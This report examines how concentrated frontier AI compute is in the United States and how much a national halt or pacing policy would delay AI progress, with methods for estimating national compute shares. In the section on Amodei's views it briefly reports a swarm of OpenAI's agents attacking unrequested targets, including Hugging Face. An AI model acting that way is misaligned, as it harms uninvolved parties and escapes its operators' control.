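# How much frontier AI development sits in one country, and what a national halt would stop

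## What a national halt would have to reach

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Building one takes tens to hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, running for weeks or months in very large data centres, and only a handful of companies can pay for that. Most of these companies are American. American firms also own most of the chips, and most of the chips are in the United States. If the United States told its developers to stop, how much of the world's AI progress would stop too, and for how long, would depend first on what the order could reach.

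### The inputs to a frontier model

A developer needs chips, data centres to house them, researchers, algorithms, data and money. Chips are the easiest of these to locate, though several countries help make each one. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, a few companies design the chips, chiefly the American firms Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. TSMC fabricates nearly all of these designs, mostly in Taiwan. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, comes mainly from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest features. China's Huawei has a separate manufacturing chain because export controls (rules, chiefly American, that limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to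 China and some other countries) restricted its access to TSMC. Huawei supplied about 6% of the AI chips of 2025.

A data centre sits in one country and draws on its power grid. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that, if growth continued, the leading machine of June 2030 would need two million chips and nine gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. A site that large cannot be moved at short notice. But the paper also predicts that power shortages will push companies towards splitting a training run across several sites, and those sites could be in different countries.

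The other inputs are harder to assign to one country. Researchers often work outside their country of citizenship, and they can move. Algorithms, the methods developers use to build and train models, spread through papers, published code and people who switch jobs, so a government can at most say where they were invented. Public web text is available almost everywhere, while private data belongs to the company that holds it. Money can be assigned to the country of the investor or of the company that spends it. Much of it goes to compute anyway. Epoch AI found that chips and the computing time to run them made up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies that give a breakdown. Most arguments about a national halt begin with compute because it is expensive, physical and countable.

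### How to count compute

AI compute is the processing capacity of specialised AI chips. Because these chips differ greatly in capacity, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI has done this by comparing the makers' peak figures for 16-bit arithmetic operations per second, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Epoch AI cautions in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that real performance varies. Two clusters with the same H100-equivalent count can do different amounts of useful work if one has slower memory or networking.

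Training compute is a different quantity: the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer spends on training one model. The two are connected by

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × fraction of the peak achieved × seconds.

An H100 peaks at about 10^15 16-bit operations per second. Running at 40% of that peak, 100,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, and 50,000 perform the same number in 180 days. A developer with fewer chips can therefore train the same model if it is willing to tie up its chips for longer.

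It also matters whether a figure describes the stock of chips or the yearly additions to it. Epoch AI put cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running, assuming new chips take one or two quarters to install. The stock had tripled in a year, so about two thirds of it was less than twelve months old. At that rate, a country's share of the world's stock would fall by two thirds if it added no chips for a year. Because a share of the stock reflects past purchases, the effect of a halt lasting several years would depend much more on who received the new chips.

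### Location, ownership and use

Suppose an American cloud company builds a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and rents it to a Chinese developer. This is plausible, since Fortune (2025) listed Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle among the companies announcing large investments there. The chips count as Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. All three counts are valid, but readers can't use a figure for "the American share of compute" to judge what a halt would reach unless they know which count it uses.

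Chips can be located in one country, owned in another and used by a company from a third. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes how a company called Aolani has leased Nvidia servers in Malaysia to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, since February 2025. Aolani has a holding structure in the Cayman Islands, so establishing the owner's nationality takes some work. ByteDance has also rented Nvidia's best chips from Oracle, an American company, for use inside the United States, The Information reported.

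Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American hyperscalers (the very large cloud companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own little and rent from companies like these, so Epoch AI also tracks who uses the compute, with methods described in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. It tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and much else, all of which could continue under an order against frontier development. The chips those developers had been using would also still work, and unless the order covered renting too, their owners could seek new customers for them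 abroad.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) sets out two principles of international law that bear on which chips a government can give orders about. Under the territorial principle, a state has jurisdiction over conduct on its own soil or with substantial effects there. An ordinary territorial law in the United States therefore binds everyone in an American data centre, including ByteDance, but not the tenants of data centres in Johor. Under the nationality principle, a state has jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. An American law based on this principle can bind any American company that owns, operates or uses a data centre abroad. It gives Washington no direct authority over a Chinese developer renting space there, but it lets Washington give orders to the developer's American landlord.

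To see how much a halt would gain by covering American companies' operations abroad, Richardson and colleagues collected 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of their investment value, and 56% of the value among projects with reported AI uses. These figures are rough because data collection ended in 2024, investment stands in for compute, coverage of China is thin, and projects worth 36% of the total value had no identifiable operator. They still suggest that an order to American companies would reach well beyond the US border. The companies might not obey it, however, since a host country may give them a contrary order.

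Export law is different again, because it applies to chips wherever they go. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (August 2026), on Chinese companies' use of Southeast Asian data centres, explained that the American rules dealt with goods crossing borders, so remote access (renting chips in another country's data centre over the internet) was mostly legal. Some Chinese companies routinely trained models abroad and ran them at home. The US Commerce Department moved to close this gap on 16 November 2026, with a rule that took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million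 units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s.

In the Johor example, the American owner could still ship its chips to Malaysia without the new country licence, subject to monthly reports. Renting more than the threshold amount to the Chinese developer would now require a licence. The rule also covers a later change of use, and Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that sites that already have such customers get 90 days to obtain a licence. American law can therefore reach foreign users abroad when the hardware falls under American export rules. The strength of that reach is unsettled, and the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable.

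### Two kinds of halt, and pacing

A US-only halt would combine the two principles and stop frontier development both on US territory and by US companies anywhere. The territorial rule would stop a Chinese company from training a frontier model on Oracle's machines in Texas, and the rule for companies would stop OpenAI from moving a training run to Malaysia. The halt would not by itself stop the Chinese developer in Johor, because the American company there rents out the machines and does not develop the model. To stop that developer, the US government would also need to bind cloud operators or refuse export licences. Developers in Paris or Beijing that use their own chips would carry on.

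In an allied halt, the US would be joined by allied countries that host developers or make chips or chipmaking tools. France would matter as a host, and Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands mainly as suppliers. A host country that joined would stop its own developers at once. A supplier could limit only the new chips that countries outside the halt add to their stock, and only if it also withheld chips or tools from them. A ban on training alone would leave TSMC free to keep selling chips, and no order to TSMC would switch off those already in Chinese data centres.

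Much of the debate in 2026 has been about pacing, which here means slowing frontier AI development by rule or agreement without stopping it. In late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as control over when AI systems above a given capability level appear within a jurisdiction, which may be one country or many. Even the meaning used here is broad, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, complains that the term is vague and could describe many different policies.

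People who favour pacing do not necessarily favour a halt. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for pacing in a post of 30 November 2026 but called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that he would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause by a single company, which stops on its own terms and resumes if nobody follows. Such a pause needs no law, but it leaves the company's American competitors at work, whereas a national halt would stop them too.

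### Who would stop and who would not

At the start of December 2026, the leading American developers are Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (the Gemini 4 models). Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) also have the compute to compete. In China, Moonshot AI (Kimi K3.1 Pro), DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance develop large models, as does Mistral (Large 4) in France. Whether any model from outside the United States counts as a frontier model depends on how close to the best models it has to be. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could pace AI development alone, holds that only one country can produce a frontier model.

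### Why a share is not a delay

Suppose the United States has 75% of the world's AI compute, close to the 72% that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives for its share, by location, of the compute delivered since 2022. A capability exists in the world once the first developer reaches it, so an American halt would change the date when that happens. It would not simply stop 75% of progress, because countries do not contribute to the frontier in proportion to their chips. Delay here means how much later the first developer anywhere reaches a given capability because of the halt.

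How long a national halt delays a capability depends on how far behind the remaining developers are and how fast they move alone. If the closest of them trails by six months and keeps up the leaders' former pace, every capability beyond the old frontier arrives six months late, whether the halted country had 75% of the compute or 40%. If it moves at half that pace, the delay is longer for more advanced capabilities. A capability that the leaders would have reached a year into the halt is eighteen months of progress ahead of the follower at the leaders' pace. The follower would need three years to reach it, so it would arrive two years late. If nobody outside the halt tried to advance the frontier, the delay would last as long as the halt. A halt in a country with 75% of the compute could lead to any of these delays.

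A country's share of compute matters because a developer with fewer chips runs fewer experiments and takes longer over each large training run. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold American advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. The arithmetic is reasonable, since Epoch AI reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half. The weak point is the assumption that capability follows a country's own compute. A reader replying to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, pointed out that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, scored at a level that an American model had first passed six months earlier, on 23 April. Astral Codex Ten observes that advances made in one country spread quickly, which would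 partly explain why this gap is shorter than the estimated lead.

We also can't assume that the delay would equal that six-month gap, because Chinese developers closed it while American companies were still advancing and could be imitated. Lifland and colleagues expect slower American progress to slow China too, since its companies would have weaker models to distil from (distillation is training one model on another's outputs) and less advanced methods to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one and argues that it will matter more as AI systems take over research, because chips will then do the work of researchers. If that is right, a trailing country short of chips would progress more slowly on its own than its present position suggests, at least while the shortage lasted.

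## Three views of what a United States halt would stop

Estimates of America's compute advantage over China are fairly close together. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put American capacity at 77% and Chinese capacity at 12%, a little over six to one. *America and China*, Dan Wang's November 2026 essay for the Hoover Institution, puts the ratio at roughly seven to one, and other writers say nine or ten. People who accept figures in this range still disagree about whether a halt would gain a useful amount of time. Many of them are discussing pacing or ordinary safety rules rather than a halt, and a lead large enough for a country to slow down may be too small for it to stop.

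### The American lead leaves room to slow down

Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very capable AI, published a detailed version of this case in October 2026. Its author, Parrack, assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks whether the United States can do it without unacceptable risk to its national security. He considers measures such as a cap on the compute that companies use for frontier research while they continue to deploy AI, and he does not argue for a halt.

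Parrack mainly argues that the United States is a few months ahead in research but several years ahead in compute. A slowdown would use up some of the research lead but would not necessarily reduce the compute lead, since companies would still want chips to serve their customers.

Extra compute speeds up research less than proportionally, since research can only partly be split into parallel tasks. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The two numbers fit a simple rule:

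relative research speed ≈ √(relative compute), since √3.5 ≈ 1.9.

If the rule holds, the American laboratory could cut its research compute by 70% and still match the Chinese one. With twice the Chinese laboratory's research compute, it would move about 1.4 times as fast and its lead would grow. Parrack suggests a policy like this, with American research spending at perhaps twice China's and the remaining compute going to safety and security. Even if the gain in research speed never appeared and the two countries' models stayed equally capable, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers in the economy and the armed forces.

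Parrack also doubts that a sprint is as fast as it looks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that delay. A lead in models is also worth little while a foreign state can steal them. A slower schedule would give American companies time to improve their security, which he thinks they are not on track to do.

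Parrack considers three objections to his argument, one of which is that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. If the United States has about 72% of the world's compute and nine times as much as China, China has about 8%. The five developers with the most compute, all American, used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, an average of less than 10% each. This is rough arithmetic based on different counts, but it suggests that a single Chinese programme with all of the country's chips would be nearly as large as an average leading American developer. The advantage of 3.5 to one would disappear unless the American companies pooled their chips too.

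Parrack's own figures look better for the United States because they compare whole countries. Suppose China has one unit of compute, the United States has nine, and China puts half a unit into research. If the United States matches that half unit, it has 8.5 units left for everything else against China's 0.5, which is the 17-to-one advantage he reports. This calculation assumes that the United States matches China's research only once. If four companies each matched it separately, the advantage in remaining compute would still be very large, at 14 to one, but each company would have to commit about 40% or more of its chips to matching China.

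Another objection is that export controls might fail while the United States is slowing down. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten quotes Institute for Progress projections that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China. If the total stock of chips also reached a two-to-one ratio, an American research budget twice the size of China's would use the same share of American chips as China's budget used of Chinese chips. Pacing would then free very little compute for other uses.

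The last objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. Having more AI workers is a good answer if the two countries' models are about equally capable, but a weaker one if China's models are better, because a larger number of less capable systems may not make up the difference. A country that stays close to its rival's level therefore needs to know quite accurately how capable the rival's models are.

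Much of this reasoning does not apply to a halt. Extra chips do not speed up research at a developer that has stopped doing it, although the developer could restart quickly. The case for a halt then depends mostly on how much foreign developers need to learn from American models. *America First* suggests that Chinese progress may follow American progress so closely that slowing American models would slow the rest of the world, even without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and admits that the evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets". It also credits Chinese laboratories with several techniques that American ones have adopted. It proposes measuring how much of each new foreign model derives from the public capabilities of American models, which would be a good way to settle the question. In the version of the policy that preserves the American lead, companies release new capabilities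 more slowly but keep improving their models in private. That would not be a halt, though it would leave rivals with less to copy.

Alexander calculates the effect of safety rules milder than a halt, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. He estimates that the testing they call for would cost a company about $25 million per model, while training the next generation of models may cost $25 billion or more, a thousand times as much. People at AI companies told him that the full cost, including staff and delays, was nearer 1% of the total, and he allows another 1% for the next round of rules. Together, that 2% would shrink an American advantage of ten to one to 9.8 to one. At its recent growth rate, training compute takes about five days to grow by 2%. The calculation is convincing for these rules, but it doesn't apply to a halt, which would remove the whole research effort. Alexander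 notes that most people who want to pause AI want a mutual pause.

The belief that the United States can slow down or stop for a useful time thus rests on four premises:

1. The United States has many times China's compute and would keep that advantage during the slowdown or halt.
2. More compute makes research faster, and increasingly so as AI systems take over research.
3. Developers elsewhere depend on American models and methods enough to slow down when American companies do.
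4. The United States would notice a rival catching up and could speed up in time.

### A halt buys little more than the present lead

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States to halt but does not expect a halt by one country to last long. In August, Lifland and colleagues at the group put the American lead in capabilities at four to eight months. Wang's estimate for the Hoover Institution is similar, at six to nine months. Lifland and colleagues estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because China would have no new American models and methods to draw on.

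China would then be moving at a third to two thirds of its former pace, and if it stayed that slow after catching up, the delay would keep growing. The one-year estimate is therefore how long the United States could stop before China caught up, not the delay from an indefinite halt. Lifland and colleagues conclude that domestic pacing can gain "at most a year or so" because they expect the United States to speed up again if China is about to pull ahead. They think international agreements could gain years and potentially decades.

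They also describe one way a halt could work. The government would require AI companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers and leave any spare chips idle, which would make frontier training impossible. Companies could still stockpile training data and find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

In August the group's members disagreed about whether slowing down aggressively at once would be clearly good or roughly neutral. By 1 December Lifland, writing for the group, wanted to pause at once, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. He thinks many years of slowdown are needed before anyone can make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence. The American lead is much shorter than that, so most of that time would have to come from an agreement with China. If talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race anyway,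 he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China by other means.

The group does not expect milder domestic measures to be enough either. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute would gain about a year, which they think is most likely not enough on its own.

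Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, also believes a halt would make the United States lose its lead, and he opposes one for that reason. "We cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI," he told reporters on 15 September, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He said losing that lead would have serious implications for national security. Johnson objects to a halt imposed by government, but not to companies slowing down by choice. He favours independent auditors and more transparency, though not a transnational agency to regulate AI.

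Johnson did not estimate how long the lead would last. He was also concerned with which country is ahead, which is separate from when the world reaches a new capability. A one-year halt could end the United States' lead and still delay the frontier by many months. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities such a lead would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last.

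In a 2023 debate about whether to pause AI, opponents of an American moratorium argued that it might backfire. It would bind only the developers within its reach, while others continued with help from research that the leaders had published or leaked. After a short moratorium, the leaders would quickly make up part of the lost ground, so progress would be unusually fast at a time when AI was more capable and more companies, some of them outside the United States, were near the frontier. During a long one, developers beyond its reach would eventually overtake the leaders. American rules would then no longer govern the most capable systems, and the new leaders might be less careful than the old ones.

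Another part of the argument was that the lead should be saved for when dangerous systems were close, because a month of extra time would be worth more then. People who want a halt now can answer that such systems are already close. The argument included no estimate of how long "eventually" would be, and the whole case for a long halt depends on how long that is. If foreign developers needed ten years to pass the old frontier, few advocates would call the halt a failure.

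Three premises support the belief that a US-only halt buys little more than the present lead:

5. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months.
6. Without new American models to learn from, Chinese developers would still reach the present frontier in about a year and then move beyond it.
7. The United States would end its halt before it let China take the lead.

### Restraint works only if rivals slow down too

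Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to slow American developers while restricting China's access to chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work before models reach critical levels of capability. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the risks.

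His September plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
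- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and they can verify compliance.

Chip controls would let democratic countries slow down without falling behind. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the September essay called on Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. The November export rule has since restricted remote access. Anthropic had given the reasoning in May, when it published two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States defends its compute advantage by tightening export controls and disrupting Chinese distillation of American models. The company thinks safety talks with China are also most likely to succeed in that scenario.

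In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) kept the three steps and said that the United States should seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He proposed a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and pacing. The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day version itself. Amodei rejects a halt because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, because he values its benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

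Lifland mainly objects that this plan seems to rely on a domestic slowdown to make the risks very small. Chip controls and an agreement among democratic countries might provide the year or two of extra time that Amodei hopes is enough, but they probably can't provide many years if the work takes that long.

Voluntary pacing is hard to arrange even within the United States. In the Carnegie Endowment interview *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Leicht says companies would first have to agree on what to limit, such as capabilities or compute, and then on how to check compliance. The government would have to remove legal obstacles and bind any company that refused. He warns that if even one major developer stayed outside the agreement, almost as much risk would remain as before. A halt imposed by law would not need the companies' consent, but it would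 need a government that wanted it, and in September Leicht saw little interest in pacing from President Trump.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, disagrees with both parts of Amodei's programme. He dissented from the calls for a slowdown in September, which Parekh (2026) notes with approval in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. He has also argued that chip controls speed up China's efforts to do without American suppliers, because companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips buy Chinese ones, and their orders pay for the next generation of Chinese chips. Nvidia would profit from sales to China, but that does not make the argument wrong.

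Alexander has answered several versions of the argument that restricting chip sales to China backfires. One is that selling chips to China would stop it from learning to make its own. He replies that China is determined to be self-sufficient and would use American chips while developing domestic ones. Another is that scarcity forces Chinese researchers to become more efficient. He answers that they were already trying as hard as they could, and that their models are no more compute-efficient than American ones. A third is that too large an American lead would alarm Beijing into making chips its top priority. He finds it odd to keep the lead small now so that it can be larger later.

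Huang and Alexander may both be right, over different periods. Controls can reduce the number of chips China has next year and increase the number it makes in the 2030s. Alexander reports that China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. If so, its current stock of chips and its access to foreign ones matter most for a halt of one or two years. Chinese self-reliance becomes a serious problem only if the halt has to last much longer.

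Officials and commentators in China regard the whole programme as an attempt to contain their country. Stan reports that the commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States is pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the eventual need for China's cooperation while asking for restrictions meant to slow China down and widen the American lead. That description is fair, since Amodei himself says that pacing should not sacrifice the lead. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who see the same motive in Johnson's refusal of a moratorium. One of them, Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would actually slow down, because each wants the others to slow while it carries on.

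Beijing's refusal may not be permanent. Singer thinks it reflects the present rivalry, and that the government may change its position if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accepts part of the Chinese objection. He argues that China will never sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to throttle trade to win limits that bind both countries. Salib would use restrictions to get a deal, whereas Amodei wants to keep the export controls in place even while the two countries coordinate. If Salib is right about China, keeping them makes a deal harder to reach.

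The case for slowing rivals through chip controls needs three more premises:

8. Export controls keep China well short of the compute it would otherwise have, despite smuggling and remote access.
9. The allied countries that make chips, memory and chipmaking tools apply the controls too.
10. China's own chip industry cannot make up the shortfall while the slowdown or halt lasts.

### The questions in dispute

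Some of these disagreements are about values or politics, such as how dangerous a Chinese lead would be and whether one extra year is worth what is given up for it. Evidence alone can't settle those, but it can help answer the following questions.

- How large is the American advantage in compute by location, ownership and use, and is it growing? Premise 1 depends on the answer, and so does the scope of any order to halt.
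- How much compute does China get from legal purchases, smuggling, remote access and its own factories? Premises 8 and 10 assume that these sources will together leave it far behind.
- What could Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands withhold, and how soon would China feel it? This is the practical content of premise 9.
- How far behind are the best Chinese models (premise 5), and could a developer in a third country take the lead instead? Nearly everyone in this debate treats China as the only serious rival.
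- How quickly do better algorithms reduce the compute that a follower needs to reach the old frontier? Fast improvement would support premise 6 even if China stayed short of chips.
- How much do foreign developers gain from American models and published research? Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If such companies keep up mainly by distillation, premise 3 is strong and a halt would slow them considerably. If they keep up through their own talent, it would slow them much less.
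- Would researchers leave the United States during a halt? Wang writes that high salaries and plentiful compute draw many Chinese researchers to American companies, and a halt would remove at least part of that attraction.
- How fast would the remaining developers advance on their own? Premises 2 and 6 point in different directions here. A country short of chips may fall further behind as AI systems take over research, or it may need only about a year to reach the point where the Americans stopped.

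## How national shares of AI compute are estimated

Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips, so every national share of compute is an estimate. Analysts work from company announcements, sales figures, customs records, satellite images and the sizes of published models. Each source misses different chips, and some show where chips are located while others show who owns or uses them.

### Lists of known clusters

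The most direct method is to list every large AI cluster that anyone has reported and add up the chips by country. Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues did this for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, published in April 2025. They searched Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", both in successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025 and country by country. A language model extracted names and chip counts from the more than 20,000 websites they found, producing about 2,500 candidates. The researchers checked these by hand and added machines from existing lists. Two Chinese-language analysts looked for systems in mainland China and Hong Kong.

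To qualify, a machine had to be on one campus and have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer when it began operating. By March 2025, that threshold was about 2,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers estimated national shares from 470 of their 825 entries. They left out 113 machines that were only planned, 92 possible duplicates, and 150 others that were too small, too uncertain, possibly spread over several sites, or unsuitable for some other reason.

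The list covers an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage varies widely between chips and companies, and this unevenness can distort national shares. The list includes 20% to 37% of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, less than 4% of Google's TPUs (the AI chips Google designs for itself) and about 2% of the Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market. It includes 43% of Meta's chips, 3% of ByteDance's, and none of Amazon's or Tencent's. Large American and Chinese fleets are both missing, so the list could overstate or understate the American share.

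The researchers could check their total for China against an estimate by the market research firm IDC. Their list had 10% of IDC's figure for 2023 and 20% for 2024. They found no reliable total for any other country. Measured in 16-bit operations per second, the American systems on the list have 4.8 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. If the list covers between 10% and 20% of each country's compute, the true ratio could be anywhere from 2.4 to 9.6. Outsiders can't easily narrow this range, because the researchers withheld their method for finding Chinese systems. After earlier reports cited Chinese websites, some of the pages lost their content or began to serve malware.

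The ratio also depends on the unit. The same clusters amount to 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 110,000 in China, a ratio of 7.7 to one. This measure uses each chip's speed in 8-bit arithmetic if the chip supports it. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a chip with no 8-bit mode counts for half as much as it would in a 16-bit comparison. The gap between the two ratios suggests that chips without an 8-bit mode were more common in the Chinese clusters.

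Epoch AI now also uses 8-bit speeds, with 16-bit speeds as the fallback. By this rule, the Siyuan 590, a chip from the Chinese designer Cambricon, counts as 0.26 of an H100. It would count as about 0.35 of an H100 based on its reported 16-bit speed.

The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, has a seventh of the H100's raw speed, but its fast memory lets it run trained models about as well as the H100 on some tasks. H100-equivalents therefore understate what H20s add to China's capacity to serve users. They may overstate what Chinese-made chips add, because these chips have less mature software than Nvidia's and may run well below their rated speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses H100-equivalents despite these problems, for lack of a better measure.

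### A worked example, and the ranking of the United Arab Emirates

Suppose that Country A has 800 units of compute and its companies disclose 20% of them, and that Country B has 200 units and its companies disclose 5%.

| | Country A | Country B | A's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in operation | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Fraction disclosed | 20% | 5% | |
| Compute on the cluster list | 160 | 10 | 94% |

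To correct the share, an analyst divides each country's listed compute by the fraction it discloses:

A's corrected share = (160 ÷ 0.20) ÷ (160 ÷ 0.20 + 10 ÷ 0.05) = 800 ÷ 1,000 = 80%.

The correction requires a good estimate of how much each country keeps secret. An analyst who believed that Country B disclosed 10% would estimate its total at only 100 units and put Country A's share at 89%.

Counting planned sites can distort estimates of national shares more than uneven disclosure does. Suppose Country C has 5 units of compute running, all of them public, and has announced 100 more for 2030. Country B has 40 times as much compute as C, but only 10 units of it are on the list. If the list counts only operating clusters, C ranks third, behind B. If it also counts announced sites and B has announced none, C moves up to second, ahead of B, with 105 units.

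Among clusters operating in March 2025, Pilz and his colleagues ranked China second and estimated that the whole European Union had 50,000 H100-equivalents. The planned clusters in their dataset would add another 920,000 H100s, more than all the compute they had found running in the United States, so including them could easily change the ranking below first place. A table that many websites copied in 2025 almost certainly counted unbuilt clusters, and it put the United Arab Emirates second, ahead of China.

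Such a table also compares countries that advertise their plans with China, which mostly does not. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's cluster data more carefully. They charted planned clusters separately and left China out of that chart because they had too little information about Chinese projects. They also treated the figures for China's operating clusters as lower bounds.

### Chip sales, owners and users

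Sales figures cover far more of the world's compute than cluster lists do, because most of the few companies that design AI chips report revenue to investors. Epoch AI's sales dataset covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. It leaves out other designers, which Epoch AI thinks account for less than 10% of the world's stock. For Nvidia, the largest seller, the calculation for each chip model and quarter is

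chips sold = revenue from AI computing × the model's share of that revenue ÷ average price.

Nvidia reports its revenue. Epoch AI takes the split between chip models mostly from the company's remarks to investors, and the prices from analysts and the press. For example, analysts estimated that Nvidia's revenue from the H20 was about $12 billion in 2024. At about $12,000 each, that is about a million chips. Each has a seventh of the computing power of an H100, so together they amount to roughly 140,000 H100-equivalents.

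Epoch AI's model can be checked against figures that Nvidia's chief executive later gave. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, outside China. The model's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high for the older chips and 15% too low for the newer ones. This is good agreement for a method that relies on guesses for most prices.

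Price errors also tend to cancel out of a national share. If H100s sold for 10% less than Epoch AI assumes, every country that bought them has 11% more of them. Errors about Chinese chips don't cancel, because only one country buys them in quantity. Epoch AI relies on outside analysts for its Huawei estimates. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) lists two full counts of Huawei chips for 2025, of about 700,000 and 800,000, while the US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI settled on about 800,000, which it converts to 530,000 H100-equivalents with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval doesn't account for the chance that the Commerce Department was right.

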